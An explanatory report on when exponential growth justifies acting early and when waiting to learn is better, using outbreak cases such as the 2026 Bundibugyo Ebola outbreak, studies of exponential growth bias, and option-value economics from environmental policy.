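# When exponential trends justify acting early and when waiting to learn is better

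## What is the choice between acting early and waiting?

When a harm seems to be growing exponentially, the people responsible for stopping it can act at once or wait until they know more. Acting at once takes less effort if the growth is real, because the problem is still small, but waiting takes even less if the growth would have stopped by itself. They usually have to decide before anyone knows which is the case.

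Suppose a health official learns of ten cases of an unfamiliar infection in a city. The number may double every four days, or the outbreak may die out within the month. The official can trace contacts, quarantine them and close schools today, or watch the count for another week.

### The two errors

If the official acts and the outbreak would have died out anyway or was never real, the city has taken burdensome measures over a false alarm. If the official waits and the outbreak is growing, it will be more than three times as large after a week, so more people will be sick and stopping it will take more work.

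Acting early can mean spending money on measures that turn out to be unnecessary. Between 2006 and 2013, the British government spent £424 million stockpiling around 40 million units of antiviral drugs against an influenza pandemic, according to Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020) in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* Patients needed only 2.4 million units, and the purchase was severely criticised. Whether it was a mistake is less clear, since insurance can be worth buying even if nobody claims on it. Unnecessary control measures may also reduce support for later ones, as Craft, Beyer and Haydon (2013) point out in *Estimating the Probability of a Major Outbreak*.

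The 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, which causes a form of Ebola disease, is a much grimmer example of late action. The virus had caused two known outbreaks before then, and both ended within six months, with 131 cases in Uganda in 2007 and 62 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2012. The third, again in Congo, reached 5,458 confirmed cases and 2,606 deaths in the 100 days after its detection (Rossow, McHale and colleagues, 2026, *The First 100 Days of Five Ebola Outbreaks*). Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, count 20 days between the first known patient's symptoms and the first positive laboratory test, and there were already 246 suspected cases by the day the outbreak was officially declared. Armed conflict and mistrust of health workers also hampered the response, so nobody can say how much of the toll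 the late start explains. Still, an official who had judged this outbreak by the previous two would have expected about a hundred cases.

It can be hard to tell which error one has avoided, even afterwards. In the same spring, an outbreak of Andes virus, a hantavirus that can pass between people, began on a cruise ship. It ended with 13 cases and three deaths, as Turner reported in *The hantavirus outbreak is over, WHO declares* (2026). The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it over only after the last contact had finished quarantine, according to ABC News' *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship over after last contact completes quarantine* (2026). The quarantine may have stopped the outbreak, but the small number of cases doesn't show that it did, because the outbreak might have died out anyway. *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* (Marziano,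 De Bellis and colleagues, 2026) simulated what would follow if one infectious person entered an ordinary population and nobody intervened, and more than 70% of the outbreaks died out within 120 days.

### Exponential growth and the doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in each equal period. If H₀ is its size at the start and r its growth rate, its size at time t is

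H(t) = H₀·e^(rt)

where e is about 2.718. The doubling time T is the time at which H has reached 2H₀. Setting H₀·e^(rT) = 2H₀ and dividing by H₀ gives e^(rT) = 2. Taking natural logarithms gives rT = ln 2, so

T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

The doubling time doesn't depend on the starting size, so going from 10 to 20 takes exactly as long as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Epidemiologists routinely convert between doubling times and growth rates. In *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026) tried doubling times of 7, 10 and 14 days, which correspond to growth rates of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 per day. The official's outbreak doubles every four days, so r is about 0.173 per day, which means 19% more cases each day than the day before.

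The table compares that outbreak, starting from its ten cases, with linear growth and an S-curve. Linear growth adds a fixed amount per period, here ten cases every four days. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The table uses a logistic curve, the standard example, with a ceiling of 2,000 cases.

| Day | Exponential | Linear | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
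| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 | 30 | 39 |
| 12 | 80 | 40 | 77 |
| 16 | 160 | 50 | 149 |
| 20 | 320 | 60 | 277 |
| 28 | 1,280 | 80 | 783 |
| 40 | 10,240 | 110 | 1,675 |

The linear column falls behind within eight days. The logistic S-curve is much harder to tell from the exponential at first. On day 12 the two differ by three cases, far less than the error in any real count, but by day 40 they differ by a factor of six. The S-curve's growth starts to slow at its inflection point, which is at half its ceiling and falls around day 30 here.

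No outbreak can grow exponentially forever, because it would run out of people to infect, and many slow down long before that. In the first two months of the Congo outbreak, confirmed cases rose from 8 to 2,073 while the doubling time lengthened from 1.5 days to 28.6, as Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues calculate in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* (2026). The 1.5-day figure is largely due to the tiny starting count. A doubling time describes past growth, so using it to predict future cases assumes either that r will stay the same or that early counts are enough to tell where cases will level off.

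### Why a small outbreak may grow or die out

An outbreak grows when its reproduction number, R, is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. R is the average number of people each infected person infects. *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007* (de Padua and Akhmetzhanov, 2026) puts R at 1.55 early in that outbreak, the first of Bundibugyo virus, and below 1 after control measures began. Each round of infection multiplies the cases by R, so responders who wait k rounds face an outbreak about R^k times as large, as Contreras, Dönges and colleagues explain in *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026).

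But R measures growth per round of infection, and the official has to plan in days. With an R of 2 and four days between rounds, new infections double every four days. Andes virus has a similar R, about 2.1 in the estimate that Marziano and colleagues use, but about 23 days pass between one person's symptoms and those of the person they infect. Its infections would therefore double only about every three weeks, which gives an official far more time to think.

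An R above 1 does not guarantee an epidemic either. While cases are few, the infected may by luck infect nobody, and the outbreak fades out. In the simplest models, the probability that it takes off is

1 − (1/R)^I

where I is the number of people currently infected; Thompson and colleagues describe this as the standard estimate. With R at 2, one infected person starts a major epidemic half the time, and ten infected people do so 99.9% of the time. The formula understates fade-out for infections in which a few people cause most of the spread. For Andes virus it would give a single case a 47% chance of fading out, whereas the simulations that Marziano and colleagues ran, which allowed for such superspreading, gave more than 70%.

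So if the official knew that R was 2, ten active cases would nearly settle the matter. But the official is unsure of R. The ten people may have caught the infection separately from animals and be passing it to hardly anyone. Contreras and colleagues note that most jumps from animals to humans fail to sustain further transmission.

The pattern of the first few cases may not show whether an outbreak will become large. Craft and colleagues simulated outbreaks of a rabies-like disease in a population of 200, after conservationists had sought advice on when to vaccinate endangered Ethiopian wolves. They trained a statistical classifier to tell small outbreaks from large ones by the gaps between the first four deaths. It did no better than chance, even though the forecaster knew R, the incubation period and the infectious period exactly.

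As cases accumulate, officials can quickly become more certain about whether an outbreak will last. *Predicting the diversity of early epidemic spread on networks* (2021) estimates that in early 2020 the probability of a lasting Covid-19 epidemic rose from below 20% to above 80% in most US states within about two weeks. But an outbreak that doubles every four days grows about elevenfold in two weeks.

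### Reasoning about costs under uncertainty

In a decision like this, *probability* means the official's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the outbreak will grow. This outbreak will happen only once, so there is no frequency to look up. Models can constrain the belief, but they always rest on assumptions. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) found that about one in 20 simulations passed 10,000 cases within three months. These simulations assumed 50 deaths by 24 May and the isolation of 70% of patients, and someone who doubts either assumption should use a different probability.

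The *expected cost* of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. Suppose (the figures are invented) that control measures cost $3 million today and are certain to work, that an uncontrolled epidemic would cost $50 million, and that an outbreak that fades on its own costs nothing. If the official gives the epidemic a 10% chance, doing nothing has an expected cost of $5 million, so acting is better. If the chance is 5%, that expected cost falls to $2.5 million, and doing nothing is better. Even at 10%, the outbreak will probably fade on its own, so a measure can be worth taking even though it will probably prove unnecessary.

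*Updating* means changing a degree of belief in response to evidence. The size of the change depends on how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other. Suppose cases double in the next four days in 80% of outbreaks that will grow and 20% of those that will fade. A doubling is then four times as likely if the outbreak will grow, so seeing one raises the official's odds of growth from 1:9 to 4:9, or the probability from 10% to 31%. If cases don't double, the probability falls to about 3%.

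At 3%, the expected cost of doing nothing is about $1.4 million, and the official would rather hold off. Information is worth paying for when it can change the decision in this way. If the official could see the four-day result today and act only on a doubling, the average cost would fall from $3 million to about $1.8 million. The $1.2 million difference is the option value of waiting, which is the expected gain from delaying a choice until more is known, before subtracting what the delay costs. But the result takes four days to arrive, and a real outbreak doubles in that time.

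A harm or expense is *irreversible* if it cannot be undone or recovered later. Deaths are irreversible, which makes waiting dangerous. But acting early can also cause irreversible losses, such as a missed term of school or money spent on drugs that expire in a warehouse. Calling a decision irreversible therefore doesn't support either choice until one also says what would be lost by making the other.

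### The count, the harm and the cost of control

So far this report has treated the outbreak as a single growing number. In practice, the quantity people track, the one they care about and the one they pay for are different, and they can grow at different rates.

People deciding whether to act early or wait usually watch a count. In the twelve days after Congo declared its outbreak, confirmed cases rose from 8 to 125, and Akem and Oben estimate a doubling time of 3.4 days. They call the estimate only descriptive, because the count depended on how many samples the laboratories could test as well as on how fast the virus was spreading. On the last of those days, McCabe and colleagues put the true number of cases between about 280 and 2,520.

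Over the same twelve days, confirmed deaths rose from 4 to 17, much more slowly than confirmed cases. But from 29 May to 14 July, in the figures that Mwenebitu and colleagues compiled, confirmed deaths grew nineteenfold while confirmed cases grew eightfold. Some of this difference is due to delay, since patients who die do so an average of eleven days after their symptoms begin, and some may come from patchy testing. Either way, anyone who used case counts as a stand-in for deaths would have overstated how fast the harm was growing in May and understated it in June.

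The work needed to control an outbreak can grow faster than the number of confirmed cases. Tracers in Congo had 541 contacts on their lists on 17 May and 2,635 ten days later, and contacts per confirmed case rose from 16.4 to 21.1. *Explosive Transitions in Epidemic Dynamics* (2022) shows mathematically that fixed capacity has less and less effect as infections multiply, until the epidemic spreads almost as if nobody were intervening. By November only 11% of confirmed cases in Congo had come from the contact lists, against a target of 95%, according to CIDRAP's *Ebola in DR Congo at 6 months*, though attacks on health workers also contributed to the shortfall.

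Control can also become easier with time. No licensed vaccine against Bundibugyo virus existed when the outbreak began. In November, Richard Hatchett, head of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, said three large trials could bring a breakthrough in early 2027, CIDRAP reported. If one succeeds, each person will be easier to protect than in May, although by then there will be far more people to protect.

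## Why would exponential growth favour acting early?

If the official's ten cases really are doubling every four days, the outbreak will never be easier to stop than it is today. The argument for acting early builds on this:

1. The harm is growing exponentially.
2. Stopping it costs more the larger it is.
3. Past some size, nobody can stop it.
4. It looks small until it has nearly reached that size.
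5. So acting early dominates waiting, meaning that it is better whatever happens.

Many people argued for acting early in March 2020, when known Covid-19 cases outside China were doubling about every four days. With anything harmful that grows exponentially, "you want to nip it in the bud early", as GovInsider's *Gradually, then suddenly* put it. According to Pulse Uganda's *The Exponential Power of Now*, the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam and the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb held an online discussion called "Why It's Better to Panic Early", and the entrepreneur Tomas Pueyo posted an essay called "Coronavirus: Why You Must Act Now". Pueyo warned leaders who were afraid of overreacting and looking stupid that the entire world would be in lockdown within two to four weeks, and that a few extra days of social distancing would have saved lives. This passage also appears in the City of Black River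 Falls' *What to Do and When* (2023). Others make a similar case about climate change (Wagner's *Timing is everything*) or AI progress (*AI pause*).

### What a week's delay costs

If a harm doubles every T days, a delay of d days multiplies it by 2^(d/T). For the official, a week's delay multiplies the outbreak by 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, whenever it happens. The same delay therefore adds more cases to a larger outbreak, 24 if there are ten cases and nearly 2,400 if there are a thousand. Under linear growth, a week's delay would add the same number each time, which is why a wait-and-see approach suits linear growth better, as Saïd Business School's *What Covid-19 has taught us about exponential change* points out.

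Compounding also multiplies the benefit of early action. Britta Jewell, an epidemic modeller quoted in Pulse Uganda, argued that people could turn exponential growth to their advantage, "but only if we intervene early". In the official's outbreak, preventing one infection today means about 128 fewer cases on day 28, compared with only 38 fewer if the infection is prevented a week from now.

The third premise sets a deadline. Suppose the city's contact tracers can cope with an outbreak of up to L cases, and there are H cases now. The outbreak reaches the limit when H·2^(t/T) = L, so the time left is

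t = T·log₂(L/H)

With ten cases, a limit of 1,000 and a four-day doubling time, that is just under 27 days. Hiring four times as many tracers would raise the limit to 4,000 but add only eight days. The official may have less time than the formula gives. With a respiratory virus that often causes no symptoms, the known cases are only "the tip of the iceberg", as the infectious disease expert Amesh Adalja says in HotAir's *How the world can avoid screwing up the response to COVID-19 again*. If there are really 40 cases, the official loses eight days. If the tracers also need a week's training, the official has fewer than twelve days left to decide.

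Few people would feel that urgency from looking at the count. *The AI Bottle* (Toback, 2026) recounts how the physicist Albert Bartlett used to illustrate this with bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. At 11:55 they take up 1/32 of the space, so the bottle is still 97% empty. Similarly, the official's outbreak would have had 31 cases twenty days before it reached 1,000.

### Too early or too late

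Supporters often compress the argument into the slogan that one can only react to an exponential too early or too late. It is unclear who coined it. A similar warning was circulating by 18 March 2020, when Aswicahyono (2020) opened *Exponential Growth and Mitigating Strategies in Responding to COVID-19 Pandemic* with a tweet by @tsetiady saying that by the time you feel you should stop an exponential, "it's probably too late". *Exponentials, Vampires, Zombies, and Tulips*, a chapter of *Red-Blooded Risk*, also warns that exponentials can go from too small to notice to too big to survive "before you can react". Neither warning includes the part about reacting too early.

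That half makes the slogan useful to someone who has to decide. When a harm goes from seeming trivial to seeming overwhelming within a few weeks, there is almost no time when a strong response looks proportionate, so a response that comes in time will usually look like an overreaction. The slogan doesn't cover which mistake is worse, but its supporters have a good reason to prefer acting too early. If the official starts control measures two weeks before they are needed, the city pays for two unnecessary weeks, about twice the cost of one, whereas starting two weeks late makes the outbreak eleven times as large.

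The slogan applies only if the growth will continue. If an outbreak is about to fade out, control measures are wasted whenever they are introduced. The slogan can remind people who already know that the harm will keep growing to act quickly, but it can't help them find out whether it will.

### Exponential growth bias

Supporters of early action also point to *exponential growth bias* to explain why people wait too long. This is the tendency to underestimate compounding, usually by treating it as closer to linear growth than it is.

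In the classic experiment, *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked for an intuitive guess at its value five years later. The correct answer is 22,026, as given in Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977). It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to guess less than a tenth of that.

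*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) found that people typically extrapolated using less than a fifth of the true growth rate. When the true series multiplied by e^b at each step, they extrapolated as if it multiplied by α·e^(βb), where α was 1 or slightly more and β was typically below 0.2. An official who made the same mistake, with α at 1 and β at 0.2, would mistake a four-day doubling time for a twenty-day one. A week's delay would then seem to make the outbreak 27% larger, when it would really make it 3.4 times as large.

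In the 1978 paper, showing people more data points didn't help them extrapolate exponential growth. This is a problem for anyone who plans to wait until the curve's direction feels obvious. People don't have the same difficulty with linear trends. When Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend scatterplots, the participants were precise and largely unbiased on linear trends.

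People estimate exponential growth better when they think in doublings. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) asked participants how many cases a country with 974 infections would have after 30 days. When the growth was described as 26% a day, 90% of participants guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. The correct answer was 999,253. When almost the same growth was described as a doubling every three days, the median guess rose to 256,000, though 67% still guessed too low. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski also recommends thinking in doublings. If cases have just gone from 500 to 1,000 in a week, 8,000 is only three more doublings away, even though it may seem far off.

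Schonger and Sele also asked how many cases the country would avoid by slowing growth from 26% a day to 9%. The answer is about 986,000, but the median guess was 8,600. This error matters more for the decision than a bad forecast does, because it is about what action would achieve. Underestimating exponential growth does not fully explain it. In their earlier experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), between 66% and 76% of participants, depending on the wording, gave a number of avoided cases smaller than the difference between their own fast-growth and slow-growth forecasts.

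*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) tested whether the bias affects what people want done. It reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

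In the second study, half the participants first read a short warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely, and they supported social distancing more than the others did. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the warning had no effect. In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Half of them made a guess for every third day up to that point. Their final predictions were 173% higher than those of people who predicted only the final number, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

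These studies show that underestimating growth can lower support for early measures. They don't show how much it delays leaders, who, unlike survey respondents, have advisers and computers. Sazhin, Helion and Smith (2021) tested delay more directly in *The Steeper the Curve, the Longer People Delay*, and found that people waited longer to decide when the curve was steeper, which is the opposite of what they should do. But that is a brief conference abstract, and leaders who understand compounding perfectly could still hesitate for other reasons. Wagner (2020), in *The Virus Is Teaching Everyone What Runaway Growth Really Means*, thinks they avoid doing too much at first because they don't want to be seen causing economic pain.

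Correcting the bias also does not help people predict how long the growth will last. A participant in the third study who multiplied correctly would have predicted a 32-fold rise in 15 days. That forecast would have been accurate only if cases kept doubling every three days.

### When the premises hold

The premise of exponential growth is the easiest to overstate. In *Conflating Convenience with Correctness*, Bhide complains that people who circulated exponential curves in 2020 assumed they knew the equation and that its parameters would never change. Early Covid-19 counts did fit an exponential, but so did internet companies' visitor numbers ("eyeballs") early in the 1999 bubble.

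For the argument to work, growth only has to last longer than the delay under consideration. If the official's outbreak is an S-curve that levels off at 2,000 cases, waiting from day 0 to day 7 still multiplies cases by 3.3, almost as much as under pure exponential growth. Waiting from day 28 to day 35 multiplies them by 1.7, and waiting a week from day 40 increases them by only 13%. Someone who uses the original doubling time late in the outbreak will therefore greatly exaggerate how much it will grow in another week.

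How much harder it is to stop a larger harm depends on the measure. Contact tracing gets much harder as cases multiply, as it did in Congo, but closing every school for a month costs about the same whether a city has ten cases or a thousand. "If you wait for big numbers, it will be too late," the Harvard physician Paul Biddinger says in HotAir. Officials who wait may have to replace a cheap measure with a very expensive one. A physician looking back on Covid-19 for WBUR (2024) thought early testing could have made stay-at-home orders unnecessary.

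Control can also get cheaper as people learn. If the number of cases grows at rate r while the cost of controlling each case falls at rate g, the total cost of control grows at rate r − g. Waiting saves money on control only if g is larger than r. For the official, the cost per case would have to halve in less than four days, and keep doing so. A new vaccine might achieve this once, but it is hard to think of anything that would do it repeatedly. Falling costs are a much stronger reason to wait when a harm doubles every ten years.

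The premise that nobody can stop an epidemic past some size is rarely literally true. The Conversation's *Coronavirus cases are growing exponentially* explains that the United States lost control over the starting value of its epidemic by waiting until mid-March 2020. People could still lengthen the doubling time by keeping their distance and washing their hands, so acting late was worse than acting early but still well worth doing. The premise fits better when a harm passes a point after which no available measure slows it down, and anyone who relies on it should be able to say roughly where that point is.

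The fourth premise is true, but it is weak evidence of danger because outbreaks that stay small and dangerous outbreaks both look small at first. An official who treats a low count as a warning sign will also be alarmed by outbreaks that never grow.

The argument also assumes that some early action would work, which its supporters tend not to mention. If the official closes the schools but the infection is spreading in hospitals, children miss school and the outbreak keeps doubling. Waiting to learn how the infection spreads might have done less harm.

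### Dominance and expected cost

Even if all four premises are true whenever the outbreak grows, the conclusion doesn't follow as stated. One choice *strictly dominates* another if it is better in every possible state of the world. But the outbreak might fade by itself, and then acting today is worse, because the city pays for control it didn't need.

The weaker conclusion that acting today has the lower expected cost can still be right. In the invented example from before, control costs $3 million today and an uncontrolled epidemic costs $50 million. We assume that a week of watching is certain to show whether the outbreak will grow, and we ignore for now the people who fall ill during that week. The table gives the cost of each choice in millions of dollars, and its last column shows how likely growth has to be before acting today is better than waiting.

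| Choice | If the outbreak grows | If it fades | Act today if growth is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act today | 3 | 3 | – |
| Wait; control costs rise with cases | 10.1 | 0 | 30% |
| Wait; control stops working within the week | 50 | 0 | 6% |
| Wait; control costs stay the same | 3 | 0 | never |

The outbreak grows equally fast in every row, but the best choice differs. At a 10% chance of growth, the official should act today if control is about to stop working and otherwise wait. In the last row, waiting is never worse, but counting the extra illness during the week of waiting would change that. If the extra cases cost $1 million to treat, acting today would be better once the chance of growth exceeded 75%.

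Acting early would be better than waiting in every case only if it left the city better off even when the outbreak faded. Some preparations may meet that standard, such as buying laboratory equipment that the hospitals need anyway, but closing the schools does not.

The 30% in the table is 1 divided by 2^(7/4), so it depends on the ratio of the wait to the doubling time. If the official needed two weeks to find out whether the outbreak would grow, the figure would fall to about 9%. An official who puts the chance of growth at 10% should therefore wait if the answer will take one week, but act today if it will take two.

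## When is waiting to learn worth more than acting?

Watching for a week could save the official money only because the city could then skip measures it didn't need. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed this kind of gain for wilderness, where development can't be undone. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, knows of no earlier economic studies that make the point. A government that leaves a wilderness alone can still build there if it later finds that few people value the land, but one that builds can't get the wilderness back if people later come to treasure it. Protecting the land therefore has an option value on top of whatever people get from it today, and may be worthwhile even if hardly anyone wants to visit.

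This extra value depends on uncertainty. Someone who knew exactly what a wilderness and a ski resort would be worth in every future year could compare the totals and never regret even a permanent choice.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, applied the same reasoning to investment. Their opening example is a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would permanently damage the park's ecology, but the government could reverse a decision to defer it at any time. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

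To find how far benefits should exceed costs before an investor acts, McDonald and Siegel assumed that a project's value fluctuates randomly. An investor who waits can still profit if the value rises and walk away if it falls, but gives up what the project would have earned in the meantime. In one of their cases, the value has no upward trend and varies by about 14% a year, and the investor discounts the future at 2% a year. A project worth exactly what it costs then brings no profit if built today, but the right to build it later is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost. The investor should wait until the benefits are twice the costs. They kept this result in the published article (McDonald and Siegel 1986), for figures they considered reasonable. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) is a book-length treatment of the theory.

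Waiting is valuable because the cost is *sunk*, meaning that it can't be recovered once spent. If the investor could always get the money back, waiting would be worth nothing.

### A two-period example

A government that delays building a canal loses some traffic in the meantime. Delay does more damage when a harm is growing exponentially, and a small invented example shows how much growth the option value of waiting can outweigh.

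Suppose stopping a threat costs K = 10, which can't be recovered once spent. The threat is real with probability p = 0.2 and would be ruinous if never stopped. An official can pay 10 now, or wait one period, learn for certain whether the threat is real, and pay only if it is. If the threat is real, waiting also adds harm D.

Acting now costs K. Waiting has an expected cost of p(K + D), so it is better when

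p(K + D) < K

which rearranges to

D < K(1 − p)/p

With these figures, the limit on D is 10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40.

If the harm is 5 today and doubles n times during the wait, the delay adds D = 5(2^n − 1).

| Doublings during the wait | Added harm if the threat is real | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 35 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 75 | 17 | 10 |

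The official should wait if the answer will take three doublings and act now if it will take four. The two choices are equally good at about 3.2 doublings, which is just under 13 days for an outbreak that doubles every four days and more than three months for one that doubles every month. The official should also be careful about optimistic estimates of how long the answer will take, because if it takes four doublings instead of three, waiting loses 7 rather than saving 1.

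Learning the truth lets the official avoid a cost of 10 in 80% of cases, so the option value of waiting is 8 however fast the harm grows. Growth affects only the expected harm from delay, which is 7 after three doublings, just below the option value, and 15 after four, well above it.

Economists also use "option value" for what is left after subtracting the losses from delay, which can make the literature confusing. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that Arrow and Fisher's *quasi-option value* measures the value of learning for someone who has held off, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures the net value of holding off. With three doublings, the value of learning is 8 and the net value of holding off is only 1. With four, the value of learning is still 8, but waiting is a mistake.

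### Irreversibility on both sides

The limit of 40 assumes that the whole cost of acting is sunk and that all the added harm is permanent. Suppose instead that the official loses only a share s of the cost if the threat turns out to be false, perhaps because the city can resell the equipment. Suppose also that only a share h of the added harm is permanent, and that the rest can be undone for free. Waiting is then better when

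p·h·D < (1 − p)·s·K

If the city can recover half the cost, the limit on D falls to 20, and waiting for three doublings is too long. If it can recover the full cost, it gains nothing by waiting. If instead all the cost is sunk but half the harm is reversible, the limit rises to 80, and the official can wait for four doublings. If all the harm is reversible, the city loses nothing by waiting.

Sunk costs are a reason to wait, while irreversible harm is a reason to act early. Pindyck explains this in terms of which surprises would cause regret. Suppose a government limits a pollutant that stays in the air for decades. If the pollutant turns out to be less harmful than expected, the government can relax the limit. If it is more harmful, even a much stricter limit will take many years to bring the concentration down. Since only bad news causes lasting regret, the government should set a stricter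 limit today.

Now suppose the pollutant disappears quickly, but companies have to install long-lived equipment to reduce it. If the pollutant turns out to be mild, they are stuck with equipment they didn't need, so that possibility favours a looser limit. Many real policies have both problems, and someone has to estimate which is bigger.

### Weighing the two in climate policy

Climate change has both problems, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and the power stations and factories built to avoid emitting them are also long-lived. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines the tension between emitting less now, in case the damage is irreversible, and investing less in pollution control, in case the equipment turns out to be wasted. In an earlier model by Kolstad, faster learning lowered initial emissions if controls had no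 sunk cost, but could raise or lower them if part of the cost was sunk, according to *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998).

Expecting to learn more later does not always mean that society should cut emissions more now, though many economists had read Arrow, Fisher and Henry as showing that it does. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, had already worked out conditions under which expected learning raises or lowers today's commitment.

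Let x be the size of today's commitment, and let V(x, b) be the best expected result someone can still achieve next period if they chose x today and then hold beliefs b. The derivative ∂V/∂x is the value of having committed slightly more. Someone who expects to learn expects b to change but doesn't know in which direction.

- If ∂V/∂x is concave in b (its graph bends downwards), spreading out the possible beliefs lowers its average, so expected learning lowers today's commitment.
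- If it is convex (its graph bends upwards), expected learning raises the commitment.
- If it is neither, the effect depends on what exactly one might learn.

Epstein illustrates the convex case with a planner who chooses how much farmland, x, to keep and can never turn a highway back into a farm. Suppose (these figures are invented) that next period the last acre will be worth either 6 more as farmland than as road or 4 more as road, with equal probability. If the planner will learn nothing before then, keeping the acre is worth 1 more on average than paving it today. That rises to 3 if the planner will learn which use is worth more, because half the time the acre gains 6 and otherwise the planner can still pave it. Expecting to learn is therefore a reason to pave less today.

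This intuitive result doesn't always hold, even when today's choice limits later ones. Someone who spends savings today cannot spend them tomorrow, yet Epstein found that expecting to learn sooner doesn't always lead people to spend less now.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem doesn't determine how expected learning should affect emissions. They derived another condition under which expected learning should lead to stronger cuts now. In the working-paper version, they also adapted an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information about damages justified weaker cuts now.

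Even for a long-lasting pollutant, irreversibility affects today's choice only if it might prevent people from doing what they want later, as Pindyck points out. A society that learns that warming is worse than it thought can cut its emissions further. In the simplest case, where costs and benefits are proportional to emissions, its past emissions constrain it only if it would then want emissions below zero. There is still a reason to start early if large cuts cost disproportionately more than small ones, because a modest cut today can replace a much more expensive one later.

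Economists have not settled how widely the pro-conservation result holds. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* argues that it holds more widely than people generally recognise but can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits at one time for benefits at another.

Pindyck's 1998 model shows how large the value of waiting can be. A policy that ends emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. Each ton of the pollutant does $20 of damage a year, a figure that fluctuates by about 20% a year with no trend. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation would justify adopting the policy once the damage reached $16 a ton. In the model, it is better to wait until the damage reaches $32, or about $60 if the fluctuations are twice as large. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy commits society to all its future costs, while a short delay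 adds only the emissions from that period.

Waiting still has value in this model when the damage is permanent. In a variant where the amount of pollutant fluctuates and the damage rises with its square, society should wait to adopt the policy until there are 13 million tons of pollutant if 2% decays each year, or 6.7 million tons if none does. Without the fluctuations, the policy would be worth adopting at once, whatever the amount.

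The $32 threshold depends heavily on the assumption that damage per ton has no trend. If society expects damage per ton to grow by 2% a year, doubling every 35 years, Pindyck's formula gives a threshold of about $18. At today's $20, even this slow exponential growth changes the answer from waiting to adopting the policy immediately.

The formula also works only if the damage grows more slowly than the discount rate, the yearly rate at which society marks down future costs (4% here). A harm that doubles every four days grows far faster, so its total discounted cost would be infinite if the doubling never stopped. No real harm keeps doubling forever, so this doesn't prove that the official should act at once. But it does mean that a rule for slow investments, such as "wait until the benefits are twice the costs", shouldn't be applied to fast outbreaks.

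Society may also not know whether the damage is growing. In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023) model a planner who doesn't know whether the cost of each unit of pollution will rise or fall exponentially, and learns by watching how it changes. The planner should act once confident enough that the cost is rising. Larger random fluctuations delay action on average. If both possible trends are steeper, the planner acts earlier on average. This makes sense because a steep trend is easier to recognise and ignoring it does more damage.

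### Reversible restrictions in March 2020

Pindyck's reason for waiting is that a policy lasts much longer than a short delay. In a fast epidemic, the delay can have the longer-lasting effect, because a city can reopen its cinemas after two weeks but can't undo two weeks of infections.

In a blog post on 17 March 2020, the economist John Quiggin compared closing bars and cinemas at once with waiting two weeks to see what happened. If the government closed them and the virus turned out to be contained, it could lift the ban, and the loss would be limited to a two-week shutdown. If it waited and the virus was spreading in those places, there was no way to limit the damage to two weeks. Quiggin thought this reasoning favoured "aggressive early action" nearly all the time, and that policymakers were wrong to wait until they were sure a measure was necessary.

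The two-period example shows why reversibility matters. Suppose the official can split the cost of 10 into stages, starting with a two-week closure that costs 1, and incur the other 9 only if the threat proves real. Acting now then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. Waiting for one doubling costs 3, so even one doubling is too long to wait, whereas the official could wait for three when the whole cost was sunk.

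This calculation assumes that the official will learn just as much with the bars closed. The hantavirus quarantine showed that this may not be true.

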